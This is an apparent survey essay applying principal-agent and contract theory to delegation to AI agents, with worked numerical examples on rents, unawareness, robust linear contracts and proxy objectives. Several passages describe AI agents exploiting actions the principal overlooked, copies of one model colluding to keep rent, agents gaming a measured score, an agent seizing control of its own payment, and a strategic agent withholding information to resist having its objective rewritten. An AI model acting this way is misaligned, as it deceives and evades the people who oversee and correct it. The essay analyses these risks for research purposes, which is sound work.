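A simple commission splits the gains from hidden ability more evenly. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) models agents whose hidden ability multiplies what they produce, and the principal offers all of them the same percentage. At a fixed percentage, the agent's pay and the principal's take both rise in proportion to ability, much as Hanson would expect. But how well a commission protects the principal depends on what the principal doesn't know. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) finds that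 when the agent has *n* possible actions and a hidden type with one dimension, the best commission earns at least 1/*n* of what the best contract of any kind would. When the hidden type has several dimensions, there is no such guarantee, even for a small, fixed number of actions.

Christiano's comparison fits a principal that can find out what the agent did, but only with effort. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies this for a customer that buys text from an AI provider and can't see whether the provider used a cheaper model. The customer gets a rough indication of quality for free and can pay for a more accurate evaluation. In one of the paper's examples, the good model costs the provider 1 and produces text worth 2, the cheap model costs nothing and produces worthless text, and the free indication is the same for both. The paid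 evaluation reveals which model the provider used, but it costs the customer 1. If the customer buys the evaluation and pays the provider 1 for good work, it has nothing left. If it doesn't buy the evaluation, it gets worthless text. The first best is a gain of 1, but the customer's payoff is 0 either way, so the whole gain is lost and the provider earns no rent.

That is the largest possible loss as a share of the first best. It can happen whenever checking the work costs as much as the work is worth, even if the agent isn't cunning. But the customer is no worse off than if it had never bought the text.

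The principal can also gain from an agent's ignorance. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) simulates small three-step tasks, averaged over 20 random trials, in which the agent is mistaken about how its actions will turn out and the principal is not. The principal had to promise higher payments than it would have promised a well-informed agent, but it paid out less and ended up better off, because the results that triggered the payments came up less often than the agent expected. The principal would lose this advantage if the agent understood its situation correctly. The simulation assumes that the principal knows both the truth and the agent's error, which reverses the usual situation, where the agent knows more.

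### Formal and real authority

An agent that knows more can gain control over decisions as well as higher pay. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. In the paper's model, a principal must choose among several projects, some so bad that nobody would pick one without knowing more. The principal and the agent can each spend effort to find out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, it picks its favorite. If only the agent finds out, it proposes the project it likes best, and the principal approves if it expects to gain.

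Suppose the principal gains 100 from its own favorite project and 60 from the agent's. The principal must spend 50*E*² to be informed with probability *E*. Aghion and Tirole also let the agent choose how hard to investigate, but here the agent's probability of being informed is fixed and represents its ability.

| Agent's chance of being informed | Principal's chance of being informed | How often the agent's favorite goes ahead | Principal's payoff |
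|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 15% | 54.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 68 |

As the agent becomes better informed, the principal's payoff rises from 50 to 68. The principal makes fewer of the decisions, although it can still overrule any of them, and it investigates less because the agent's proposals are a decent substitute for its own research. In the full model, the principal's investigation also affects the agent's effort. A principal that investigates a lot often overrules its agent, which gives the agent less reason to look for good projects. The principal can therefore gain by being too busy to interfere or by giving up its formal right to overrule.

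In this model, delegating to a better-informed agent raises the principal's payoff, as Hanson expects, but gives the agent most of the control, as Christiano fears. Whether the principal is worse off overall depends on how much it values control for its own sake, which the payoffs leave out. The gain also depends on the principal knowing roughly how much it benefits from the agent's favorites. A principal that knew they were harmful would reject every proposal it couldn't check, and would get a payoff of 50.

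### How large the loss can be

Some theorems bound the loss for all possible parameter values, which examples can't do. These theorems bound different ratios, so it matters which ratio a given theorem is about.

The theorem mentioned earlier, which compares the largest total that the two parties could produce with the total they do produce, appeared in its published form in Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2016), *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability*. Better results must still be stronger evidence of more effort. With more than two possible results, each extra bit of chance of the best result must also cost the agent at least as much as the last, and the total must rise with effort up to a single peak. Write $p_e$ for the chance of the best result at effort level $e$, with $n$ levels. Then

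$$\frac{\text{largest possible total}}{\text{actual total}} \;\le\; 1+\sum_{e=2}^{n}\frac{p_e-p_{e-1}}{p_e} \;\le\; 1+\ln\frac{p_n}{p_1}$$

In the worked example, the middle expression is 1 + 0.4/0.8 = 1.5, so with those odds the two parties produce at least two-thirds of what they could, whatever the prize and the cost of effort.

The proof compares the principal's payoff with the increase in the total from more effort. If the principal pays for one more level of effort, its own payoff is at least as large as that increase. So if it declines, the increase can't be larger than the payoff it already gets. With two levels, more effort can therefore at most double the total. With more levels, the same argument applies at each step, so the worst ratio grows with the number of levels and reaches *n*.

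Balmaceda and colleagues construct a family of cases in which the ratio of the best possible total to the total achieved comes as close as one likes to *n*, the number of effort levels. In a version with three levels and a prize of 10,000, the agent succeeds 1% of the time at no cost, 10% of the time at a cost of 811, and always at a cost of 9,730. The expected prize minus the agent's cost is 100, 189 and 270 respectively. Inducing the highest level takes a bonus of 9,910, which leaves the principal with 90, and inducing the middle level leaves 99 on average. The principal does better by paying no bonus and keeping 100, so the parties produce 100 out of a possible 270, a ratio of 2.7. The ratio gets closer to 3 if each level multiplies the chance of success by more than ten.

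The limit on the ratio grows only with the logarithm of how much careful work can raise the chance of the best result, so the result is less alarming for agents with many options. If careful work at most doubles that chance, the ratio never exceeds 1.69, even if the agent can choose among a million degrees of care. If careful work raises it a thousandfold, the limit is 7.9. One reason for caution is that the optimal contract in this model pays only for the very best result, which Balmaceda and colleagues call implausible as a description of real contracts.

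This ratio leaves out the principal's own share, which *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) covers. The paper compares what the principal earns under the best contract of any kind with what the principal earns under the best linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed percentage of the result. If the agent has *n* actions, the best contract earns the principal at most *n* times as much as the best linear one. Another limit on this multiple grows only with the logarithm of the spread in the actions' average rewards, and a third grows with the logarithm of the spread in their costs. All three limits hold even when the linear contract is compared with the first best, and none requires better results to be stronger evidence of more effort.

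So a principal that knows the actions, their costs and their average rewards can get at least 1/*n* of the first best by offering the right percentage. If the agent's best action is worth less than 1,024 times its worst, the proof guarantees the principal at least a twentieth of the first best, however many actions there are. Balmaceda's construction shows that no contract can improve on the 1/*n* guarantee in general, since the principal there keeps 100 out of 270 and its share approaches a third.

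Linear contracts reach the limit of *n* in a different kind of case. With four actions, Dütting and colleagues' construction can produce results worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 at costs of 0, 8.1, 97.2 and 996.3. To move the agent up each level, a principal who pays a percentage must raise it to 90, then 99, then 99.9, and so keeps 1 at every level. But the principal can tell from the result which action the agent took, so it can pay 996.3 for the top result and nothing otherwise, and keep 3.7, the whole first best. The entire loss comes from restricting the contract to a percentage, so this lower bound is not evidence that capable agents cause large losses.

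Dütting and colleagues think few popular versions of the model combine many actions, a huge spread in rewards and a huge spread in costs. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) repeats that linear contracts do badly only when all three occur together. A salesman's job rarely has all three, but a general-purpose AI agent's might, since the same system can spend a few cents on a quick answer or a large sum on a long research project.

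### Agents with very many options

The number of actions grows quickly once an agent can combine them. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) surveys models in which the agent may choose any subset of *n* actions, such as which tests to run on a piece of software. Ten actions give 1,024 subsets, and a guarantee of 1/1,024 of the first best is very weak. When the project can only succeed or fail, a percentage is as good as any other contract, so the principal only has to find the best percentage. Even this can be difficult, since *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (2026) notes that listing what every subset achieves may take exponentially many numbers. That paper and others therefore look for contracts that come close to the best one. *One Action Too Many* (2025) cites a result of this kind for teams of agents who each choose from many actions. If each added action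 contributes less than the one before, a manageable number of questions about what the agents would do at given prices is enough to find such a contract.

An agent may also try one action, look at the result, and decide whether to try another. *Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (2024) models an agent that works this way and then submits one of its results, as an AI agent might write several programs and submit one. Even with only three possible results, the best contract can outperform the best percentage contract by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of actions.

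The fallback protects only a principal that can work out what each contract leads to, so the difficulty of that calculation matters. Saig and colleagues prove that with unlimited numbers of actions and evaluation results, no efficient method can guarantee the customer any fixed fraction of its best possible payoff, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. An efficient method does exist when the provider has only a small number of models to use. A customer that can't find the best contract can still refuse to buy, so this kind of difficulty makes it lose potential gains but doesn't expose it to harm.

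The agent's skill at calculating also matters. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) considers agents that take the action the principal recommends unless another action pays better by more than a fixed amount. With such an agent, a linear contract can secure the principal a constant share of the first best, regardless of the number of actions, *n*. If the agent pursues every gain, however small, linear contracts can't guarantee more than 1/*n* of the first best. In the worked example, an agent that ignored gains of up to 1 would work for a bonus of 22.5, and its rent would be 8 instead of 10.

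This theorem comes close to an exception to Hanson's claim about smarter agents. The better guarantee depends on the agent being slightly inexact or willing to pass up small gains. A more capable agent loses the inexactness, but its designers might still be able to train it to pass up small gains.

### Complex tasks

Carlier and Davidson expected rents to rise with complexity. They based this on *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents*, a theoretical paper by the economists Bruno Biais and Augustin Landier, who argue that complex and opaque tasks are harder to monitor.

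The worked example shows this if the principal can no longer tell for certain whether the task succeeded. Suppose the principal has to rely on a check that is wrong one time in four. An agent that works then passes with probability 0.65, and one that coasts passes with probability 0.45. The bonus has to rise from 25 to 50, which raises the rent from 10 to 22.5 and leaves the principal with 47.5. If the check is wrong one time in three, the rent from paying for effort would be 35. The principal would keep 35 by paying for effort and 40 by not paying, so it lets the agent coast, and the loss reaches its maximum of 30.

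More capable AI agents take on work that people find harder to judge, which makes the check less accurate, but AI systems can also do some of the checking. The rent therefore depends on whether the principal's ability to judge the work keeps up with the agent's ability to do it.

When an agent can do more work at once, the principal can also tie its pay to the combined result. Balmaceda and colleagues use a model by Christian Laux in which one agent handles many identical tasks whose successes are independent, and the principal pays only if every task succeeds. An agent that shirks on all of them is almost never paid, so the total rent in the worked example is 10*N*/(2^*N* − 1) for *N* tasks. That is 10 for one task, 6.7 for two, and about 0.1 for ten. The total rent shrinks as the agent does more work, which is much better for the principal than Hanson's proportional rule.

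The result holds only if the successes are independent. If one weakness in an AI system makes it fail all ten tasks or none, the ten tasks are effectively one large task, and the rent is 100.

### Competition, and competition among copies

Biais and Landier also argue that competition could limit rents when the agents differ. In the worked example, a rival whose careful work cost only 5 would let the principal keep 70 instead of 60. If the agents are identical and have nothing to stake, an agent who underbids will not work carefully.

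Comparing identical agents can still be useful. Suppose two agents each do one of two similar tasks. With probability 0.4, both tasks are easy and an agent succeeds whether or not it works. Otherwise both are hard, and an agent succeeds two times in three if it works and never if it doesn't. Each agent's overall chance of success is the same as before, 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it doesn't. The principal now pays a bonus of 75 to an agent that succeeds when the other fails.

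If the other agent works, an agent that coasts is never paid, because it succeeds only on easy tasks, where the other agent also succeeds. An agent that works is paid with probability 0.6 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/15, so its expected pay is 10, which equals its cost of working. It therefore earns no rent, and the principal keeps the first-best payoff of 70 per task.

This bonus scheme may not work with two copies of one AI model, because the copies may fail on the same hard tasks. If they always do, two hard-working copies never produce one success and one failure, so neither ever earns the bonus and the principal has to go back to paying 25 for each success. If they often fail together, but not always, the bonus has to be larger because the copies earn it less often.

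Copies may also cooperate. If they care about their joint income, one can work while the other deliberately coasts, and they need no side payments if they share the same goal. The working copy is then paid for every hard task it completes, which happens with a probability of 0.4, so it earns 30 on average. After the cost of 10, the pair has a surplus of 20, or 10 each, which is the rent that the comparison was supposed to remove. The principal gets 80 from one task and 40 from the other, pays 30, and keeps 90, or 45 per task. It would have kept 60 per task by ignoring the comparison and paying each copy the ordinary bonus.

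Cooperation does less damage when the principal pays for the whole batch, as in Laux's model, because copies that share a goal are then in the same position as a single agent doing all the tasks. Overlapping errors are a problem under both schemes. Two models from different developers are therefore more useful to the principal than two copies of one model, to the extent that they make different mistakes and don't share a goal. Competition between the developers also keeps the price down, whereas a single company that supplies all the copies can charge a monopoly rent as well.

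## Models in which the principal does not know what the agent can do

The models in the previous section give the principal a complete list of what the agent might do. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, the microeconomist Daniel Garrett describes what can happen without one. Suppose a principal rewards an AI agent for reducing carbon dioxide and believes the agent can do this only by capturing and storing the gas. The agent knows of a chemical reaction that also removes the gas but indirectly kills everyone. The principal has then unintentionally offered to reward the agent for using that reaction.

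Garrett warned that the literature doesn't rule out such outcomes, and his reason was that a model like this is easy to write down. Carlier and Davidson had described the example to him from memory and got it slightly wrong. In the original, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone asks a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it develops a catalyst that restores the seawater but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

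### Unawareness and uncertainty

Garrett's principal has never thought of the deadly reaction, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Zhao (2010), in *Unawareness and Contracts*, calls this condition unawareness and distinguishes it from uncertainty. People who are uncertain about something know that they don't know it, while people who are unaware of it don't even know that. His examples include a car buyer who never considers that the dealer might change a feature the contract doesn't mention, and a hotel guest surprised by the price of a telephone call.

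The usual economic model, in which each person has a list of possible states of the world, cannot represent unawareness. Zhao's thesis reproduces a proof of this by Eddie Dekel and colleagues. They assume that someone unaware of a thing doesn't know it and doesn't know that they don't know it, that nobody can know they are unaware of a specific thing, and that someone unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it.

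Suppose Ann is unaware of the deadly reaction. By the last assumption, she is also unaware of her unawareness. By the first, she therefore doesn't know that the statement "Ann doesn't know that she is unaware of the reaction" is true. But by the second, she can never know that she is unaware of the reaction, so the statement is true in every possible state of the world. In the usual model, everyone knows whatever is true in every state, so Ann can't exist in that model.

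Later theorists solved the problem by modeling people who never consider certain questions. In Zhao's example, a worker considering a job asks whether the salary is high or low but never asks whether the working conditions are good or bad. Salary and conditions together give four possible states of the world, but the worker distinguishes only two.

This weakens Hanson's appeal to the size of the literature, because no paper that uses the usual model could include a principal like Garrett's.

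### What the unaware party loses

*Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (Zhao, 2008) adds unawareness to the standard model of hidden action. Either party may be unaware of some of its own possible actions or the other's. The principal bases the contract on its guess about which actions the agent has thought of, and can use the contract to tell the agent about more. Either party may be surprised after they sign. Carlier and Davidson describe a model of this kind in which an employer doesn't realize that a worker can improve short-run results at the expense of the employer's later profits. The worker gains from knowing how to do this, and the employer loses when the worker does it.

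More often, economists assume that the agent is the unaware one, and then the principal may profit from keeping quiet. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) shows that this depends on what the agent does by default. In the worked example, working costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of winning 100 from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose the agent works hard out of habit and has never thought of coasting. The principal can pay a flat 10 and keep 70 on average, whereas offering a bonus for success would alert the agent to coasting and leave the principal with only 60. If the agent instead coasts out of habit and has never thought of working harder, the principal keeps only 40 by staying quiet, so it does better to explain what hard work involves and pay the bonus.

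Auster (2013) also studies a fully aware principal, who decides which possible events to mention in the contract. An agent that hasn't thought of certain events may accept a worse deal, but the principal can't make pay depend on an event without mentioning it. The best contract mentions events that are unlikely but reveal a lot about the agent's effort.

In these two models the party that understands more writes the contract. Fewer papers study the reverse case, which matters for AI, where the party that understands less writes it. In *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, an investor chooses which projects an expert may undertake, and the expert is aware of more possible states of the world than she is. If she is already aware of many of them, the expert tells her the rest. Otherwise the expert tells her only some of the rest or none. An investor who is less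 aware tends to allow the expert more projects, which gives the expert a stronger reason to keep her unaware. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, by the economists Sarah Auster and Nicola Pavoni, also studies a principal who delegates without fully understanding the situation.

Models of delegation like these usually have no wages. The principal controls the agent by limiting what it may do, which Carlier and Davidson compare to confining an AI system. If the principal can enforce a list of permitted actions, actions it never thought of do no harm because they aren't on the list. But the models assume the principal can enforce its limits, so they can't show whether people could confine a capable AI agent.

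Whether a principal learns what it has overlooked also depends on who gains from telling it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2023) studies a buyer that hasn't thought of all the costs its suppliers might have. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, it learns about all of them, but if it has overlooked only low costs, it doesn't.

The earlier supplier example shows why. The principal wants ten units worth 5 each. If it thinks every supplier can make a unit for 2, it offers 20 for all ten, and a supplier gains by mentioning that others need 3, since that raises the offer to 30. If it thinks every supplier needs 3, it offers 30, and a supplier that can make a unit for 0.5 says nothing and makes a profit of 25. The principal keeps 20. If it knew that half the suppliers could make a unit for 0.5, it would offer 5, go without the goods half the time, and keep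 22.5 on average.

The principal has overlooked a cheaper way of doing the job properly, so it loses little and still gets the 20 it expected. In Garrett's model, the principal does not know about a way of doing the job that destroys something else, and the contract does not limit that loss.

### Whether the models only return their assumptions

Carlier and Davidson expected little from modeling AI accidents in this way, partly because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. The model also assumes that the principal will overlook a catastrophic action, which is mostly what people who disagree about AI accidents disagree about. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks that simple terms in an AI system's objective would rule out harmful actions. If he built such a system, no agency model could show whether he had missed a harmful action. Nobody knows what a far more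 capable AI agent could do, so modelers also have to guess what the harmful action would be.

They are right about the size of the loss. In the first section's example, the principal ended up with −125 because the overlooked action broke something worth 200. If that thing had been worth 2,000, the principal would have ended up with −1,925. The model gives no basis for choosing between the two figures.

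The model of the investor and the expert gives some support to Hanson's reply that simple models can still be useful. In the model, an agent has more reason to withhold information from a principal who is already less aware, which is not obvious in advance. But results like this concern what an agent will reveal, while the dispute over AI accidents is mostly about what people will fail to think of.

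Carlier and Davidson mention a more realistic case in a footnote, where the principal knows that there is some chance of a disaster it can't describe. A principal under competitive pressure, perhaps in a war, might accept that chance even though humanity as a whole would be worse off. Suppose delegating earns each of a hundred principals 10 and carries a 1 percent chance of damage of 5,000, which all hundred share equally. Each principal's own share of the expected damage is 0.5, so it gains 9.5 by delegating, whatever the others do. If all of them delegate, each bears expected damage of 50 and ends up 40 worse off than if nobody had. Every principal knows of the danger and reasons correctly, and the loss comes from harm to third parties, which the basic contract model leaves out.

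### Carroll's guarantee

A principal that suspects its list of the agent's actions is incomplete can take that into account when choosing a contract. Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) models a principal that knows some of the agent's actions and believes that any others might exist. The principal judges each contract by the worst result it could get when the agent, which knows all its options, picks the one best for itself. It doesn't assign probabilities to the unknown actions. As in the worked example, the agent never has to pay the principal.

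Suppose the principal pays the agent a share $a$ of whatever it produces, and one known action produces $Y$ on average at a cost of $c$ to the agent. The agent can always take that action and clear $aY - c$, so if it chooses something else, it must expect to clear at least as much. Its pay is at least what it clears, because its costs can't be negative. The principal's part of the output is always $(1-a)/a$ times the agent's part. Therefore, whatever the agent does,

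$$\text{principal's payoff} \;\ge\; \frac{1-a}{a}\,(aY-c)$$

Carroll gives the example of an agent that receives a third of the output and has a known action that would earn it 400. The principal receives twice as much as the agent, so the principal is sure of at least 800 on average.

Suppose the known action produces 100 and costs the agent 25. A larger share of the output gives the agent more to lose by switching to a worthless action, but leaves less for the principal.

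| Agent's share of output | Agent clears from the known action | Principal keeps if the agent takes it | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 55 | 20 | 13.8 |

A principal that was sure the known action was the only one would pay the agent 25% of output and keep 75. The agent would then net nothing from the known action, so it would prefer almost any costless alternative, even one that produced next to nothing. Giving the agent a share of one half provides the best guarantee, 25. In the worst case the agent finds a costless action that produces just over 50 on average, takes half of that, and leaves the principal with about 25. In general the best share is $\sqrt{c/Y}$ and the guarantee is $(\sqrt{Y}-\sqrt{c})^2$.

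Carroll proves that no single contract, however complicated, guarantees the principal more than the best contract that pays the agent a fixed percentage of output. The principal knows only that the agent's payoff will be at least a certain amount, and a fixed percentage is the best way to turn that into a minimum for the principal's own payoff. Offering the agent a choice of contracts doesn't raise the guarantee.

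This is the best formal support for Hanson's position among models in which the principal lacks knowledge. The agent is perfectly rational and may have any number of actions that the principal has never imagined, yet the principal still gets at least 25. Finding more options doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the agent still nets at least what it would from the known action. The earlier guarantee of 1/*n* of the first best, which is a share of everything the agent could achieve, does weaken as the number of actions grows.

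Carroll's guarantee doesn't limit the agency loss, which is the gap between what the principal gets and what it could have had with full information. Suppose the agent receives half of the output and discovers an action that produces 1,000 at a cost of 600. It would lose 100 by taking that action, so it sticks to the old one, which leaves the principal with 50. With full information the principal could have had 400, so the agency loss is 350.

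### When the agent can do damage

Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero, so the agent can waste the principal's opportunity but can't destroy anything the principal already has. He calls this a normalization and explains in a note how to adjust the contract if the minimum is different. The adjustment matters for AI agents because the accident scenarios involve destruction.

Suppose the principal pays a half share and doesn't realize that output can be negative. The agent finds a costless action that produces 200 with probability 0.3 and −1,000 otherwise. It gets 100 when the action succeeds and nothing when it fails, or 30 on average, which is more than the 25 it nets from the known action. The principal gets 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 1,000 = −670 on average. The agent doesn't have to want the damage to choose this action, because limited liability makes it indifferent to the losses.

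A principal that knows output can fall to −1,000 can instead pay the agent a share of the amount by which output exceeds −1,000. The agent then always loses pay by causing damage, but it also gets paid for damage it doesn't do. The best share is about 15%, so the principal pays the agent 166 for ordinary work that produces 100. In the worst case the principal ends up with about −207.

If the most damage the agent can do is $D$, the same calculation gives a best guarantee of $125 - 10\sqrt{100+D}$. This is positive only if $D$ is below 56.25, just over half of what the known action produces. If $D$ is larger, a principal that judged contracts by their worst case would do better not to delegate. Its losses are then still limited, but only because it knows how much damage is possible and can do without the agent.

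Carroll also warns that the model is not suitable if the agent might gain a great deal privately from bad actions, for instance by stealing all the output. A private gain acts like an increase in the cost of the known action, since the agent gives up that gain by doing what the principal wants. If an unknown action could bring the agent a private gain of 24, the guarantee in the example falls from 25 to 9, and at 75 it disappears. An AI agent that cares about its pay mainly as a means to something else could have private gains of any size. It might also take control of the payment itself, and then the contract would no longer bind it.

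### Paying for what the principal can measure

Carroll's principal also observes everything it cares about, since the agent's pay depends on the whole output. Economists study the opposite case in multitask models, where an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) summarizes the main result, from work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) and by George Baker. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks can pull effort away from the others, so the principal may do better with weaker rewards.

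Suppose an agent will work ten hours for a flat wage and divide them between speed and safety as the principal asks. The result is worth the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on safety, and the principal can measure only speed. With the flat wage, the agent spends five hours on each and the result is worth 25. With any bonus for speed, it spends all ten hours on speed and the result is worth nothing.

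In a second example, in the spirit of Baker's work, agents differ in their skill at manipulating the measure. An agent can help customers, or it can coach them to give high satisfaction scores. A unit of help is worth 10 to the principal and adds 1 to the score. A unit of coaching is worth nothing to the principal and adds $k$ to the score. Each kind of effort costs the agent half the square of the amount it supplies. The principal charges a fee up front and pays a fixed amount per point.

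If coaching is impossible, the best rate is 10 per point. The agent then supplies 10 units of help, and a fee of 50 takes its whole surplus, so the principal gets 50. A principal that knows about coaching and knows $k$ lowers the rate to $10/(1+k^2)$ and changes the fee to match. A principal that has never thought of coaching keeps the rate at 10 and the fee at 50.

| Points per unit of coaching ($k$) | Principal knows about coaching | Principal has never thought of it |
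|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | −50 |
| 3 | 5 | −850 |

The informed principal can lose the whole gain of 50 but no more, because it can always weaken the reward. The unaware principal's payoff is $50 - 100k^2$, which falls without limit as the agent gets better at coaching. The agents in the two columns are identical, so the whole difference comes from what the principal knows.

Even an unaware principal could protect itself crudely by capping the payment. It expects a score of 10 and a payment of 100, so it could refuse to pay more than 100. When $k$ is 3, the agent then reaches a score of 10 mostly by coaching, and the principal ends up with −40 instead of −850. However large $k$ becomes, the principal can't lose more than 50, though the cap doesn't bring back the help it wanted.

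### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

A cap on pay limits the principal's payments, but not the damage an agent does in pursuing a high score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this kind of damage in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes, all of which a person values, and physical limits force trade-offs among them. The person gives an AI agent a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the agent changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as much as possible. The agent has no other aims, and there are no wages or rents.

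One example is a system that ranks posts for users. The designer values the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system maximizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14, when no variety or well-being is left.

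The designer ends up somewhat worse off than at the start, but the loss is limited because the neglected attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as one likes under two conditions. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. For any level of welfare, however low, the agent then ends up below it, whichever attributes the proxy covers and whatever method the agent uses. Conversely, they prove that if the first condition fails, an agent could pursue some proxy to the limit without driving welfare down in this way.

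The first condition holds, for example, if the value of each attribute doesn't depend on the others and each extra unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it takes, as people get more of it. Suppose there are two attributes, $x$ and $y$, that always sum to zero, and welfare is $-e^{-x}-e^{-y}$. At the start $x$ is −1 and $y$ is 1, and the proxy covers only $x$.

| Units moved from $y$ to $x$ | Welfare |
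|---|---|
| 0 | −3.1 |
| 1 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −3.1 |
| 4 | −20.1 |
| 6 | −148.4 |

The first unit helps because $x$ was too low. The second undoes the gain, and every later unit does more harm than the one before. Whether the proxy helps or harms therefore depends on how far the agent pursues it. In the model, outcomes improve until they peak, so a long run of improvement, like the one since the Industrial Revolution that Garfinkel pointed to, is weak evidence about what happens after the peak.

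An agent can also serve the principal badly when its proxy leaves nothing out but is slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a proxy that rewards reaching the goal but also gives a little reward for reaching a useful intermediate step. Suppose the goal is worth 100, but the agent must wait about a thousand steps after reaching it for another chance, so pursuing it yields about 0.1 per step. If the proxy gives 0.2 for every step spent at the intermediate stage, the agent stays there forever. The principal then gains nothing, even though the proxy's error is only 0.2 per step and the goal is worth 100.

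### The remedies they prove

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can avoid these losses in several ways. One is to require the agent to leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

The alternative is to let the person intervene at regular intervals, either giving the agent a new proxy or switching it off. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the agent sacrifices an enormous amount of a neglected attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The person can do better if the agent is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from a neglected attribute only to put them into the proxy. The proxy should then cover the attributes that currently matter most to the person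 relative to the resources they require. Small gains on that proxy make the person better off, and the person can replace it as priorities change.

This works only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how quickly the person responds. In the two-attribute example, a person who checks after every unit stops the agent at the peak, with welfare at −2.0. If the agent moves six units between checks, welfare is already −148.4 when the person looks. Capability enters the model here as speed, and a faster agent does more harm between checks even though it is no more devious.

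Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each check, the proxy covers the attributes that matter most and least at that point, and the agent leaves the other attributes unchanged.

All the interactive remedies rely on the person being able to see the whole state of the world at each check, including the attributes that the proxy leaves out, and knowing how much each one matters. Christiano's essay describes people who can no longer do this. The model therefore supports each side under different conditions. Losses stay limited while people can see what is happening and react in time, but they can grow very large if people set a goal and leave the agent to pursue it.

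### Why incomplete human contracts usually work

People manage well with incomplete contracts, which is odd if incomplete objectives are this dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nearly all the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to the reward functions that define what AI agents pursue. The people who write either one can't think of every circumstance, and thinking of more takes effort. Some things they care about can't be put into a form that a court could verify or a system could learn. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose, expecting to fill them when they know more.

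They argue that human contracts work anyway because law and custom supply terms that the parties never wrote down. A mover hired to carry boxes quickly knows without being told not to smash a vase standing in the way. If the mover smashes it, a court or an angry neighbor can respond. They propose research on AI agents that could fill gaps in the same way, by working out what the surrounding norms require.

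The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model pursues only what its proxy covers, but people rarely do that. The modest losses in human agency relations are therefore good evidence about AI agents only to the extent that AI agents also take account of what the principal left out. An AI agent that understands human norms very well would know what the principal meant, but it might not act on that knowledge.

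Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider AI agents that reason strategically about their own rewards. Such an agent might withhold information to keep people from rewriting its objective. When the parties to a human contract discover that it calls for the wrong action, they renegotiate, and the old contract determines how much the principal must offer the agent to accept a new one. By analogy, people might have to compensate a strategic AI agent for accepting a new objective. Replacing the proxy at each check works only if the agent doesn't resist, so this compensation would add to the cost of that remedy.

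### Hanson's request for a concrete model

Hanson asked for a concrete model in which a gap in intelligence creates large agency problems, but recent formal work on AI mostly still assumes a clever principal. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the principal designs the reward for a language model and predicts the model's response exactly.

In one example, a language model starts out giving a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses those values as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%, and the user gets 1.23 on average. If the designer exaggerates the difference by using rewards of 0 and 3, the share rises to 69% and the user gets 1.69. Wang and colleagues also cap the reward, because a very large one can push the model into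 incoherent answers that score well. Their designer knows how far to exaggerate because it understands the agent perfectly.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, comes closer to the situation that worries Hanson's critics. He argues that as AI systems become more general and more widely used, people find it harder to know what the systems are doing, and conflicts among the people the systems affect get worse. His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't calculate how much a principal would lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who do prove results about losses, leave the limits of human rationality to future work.

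Researchers have therefore met Hanson's request only in part. Concrete models now exist in which a principal suffers unlimited losses because it left something out and a competent agent exploited the gap or ignored it. In the small coaching example, the unaware principal's losses grow with the agent's skill. But in each of these models, the modeler decides what the principal overlooks. None uses the agent's advantage in reasoning to derive how much the principal will miss, how soon it will notice, or whether it will take a precaution such as a cap.

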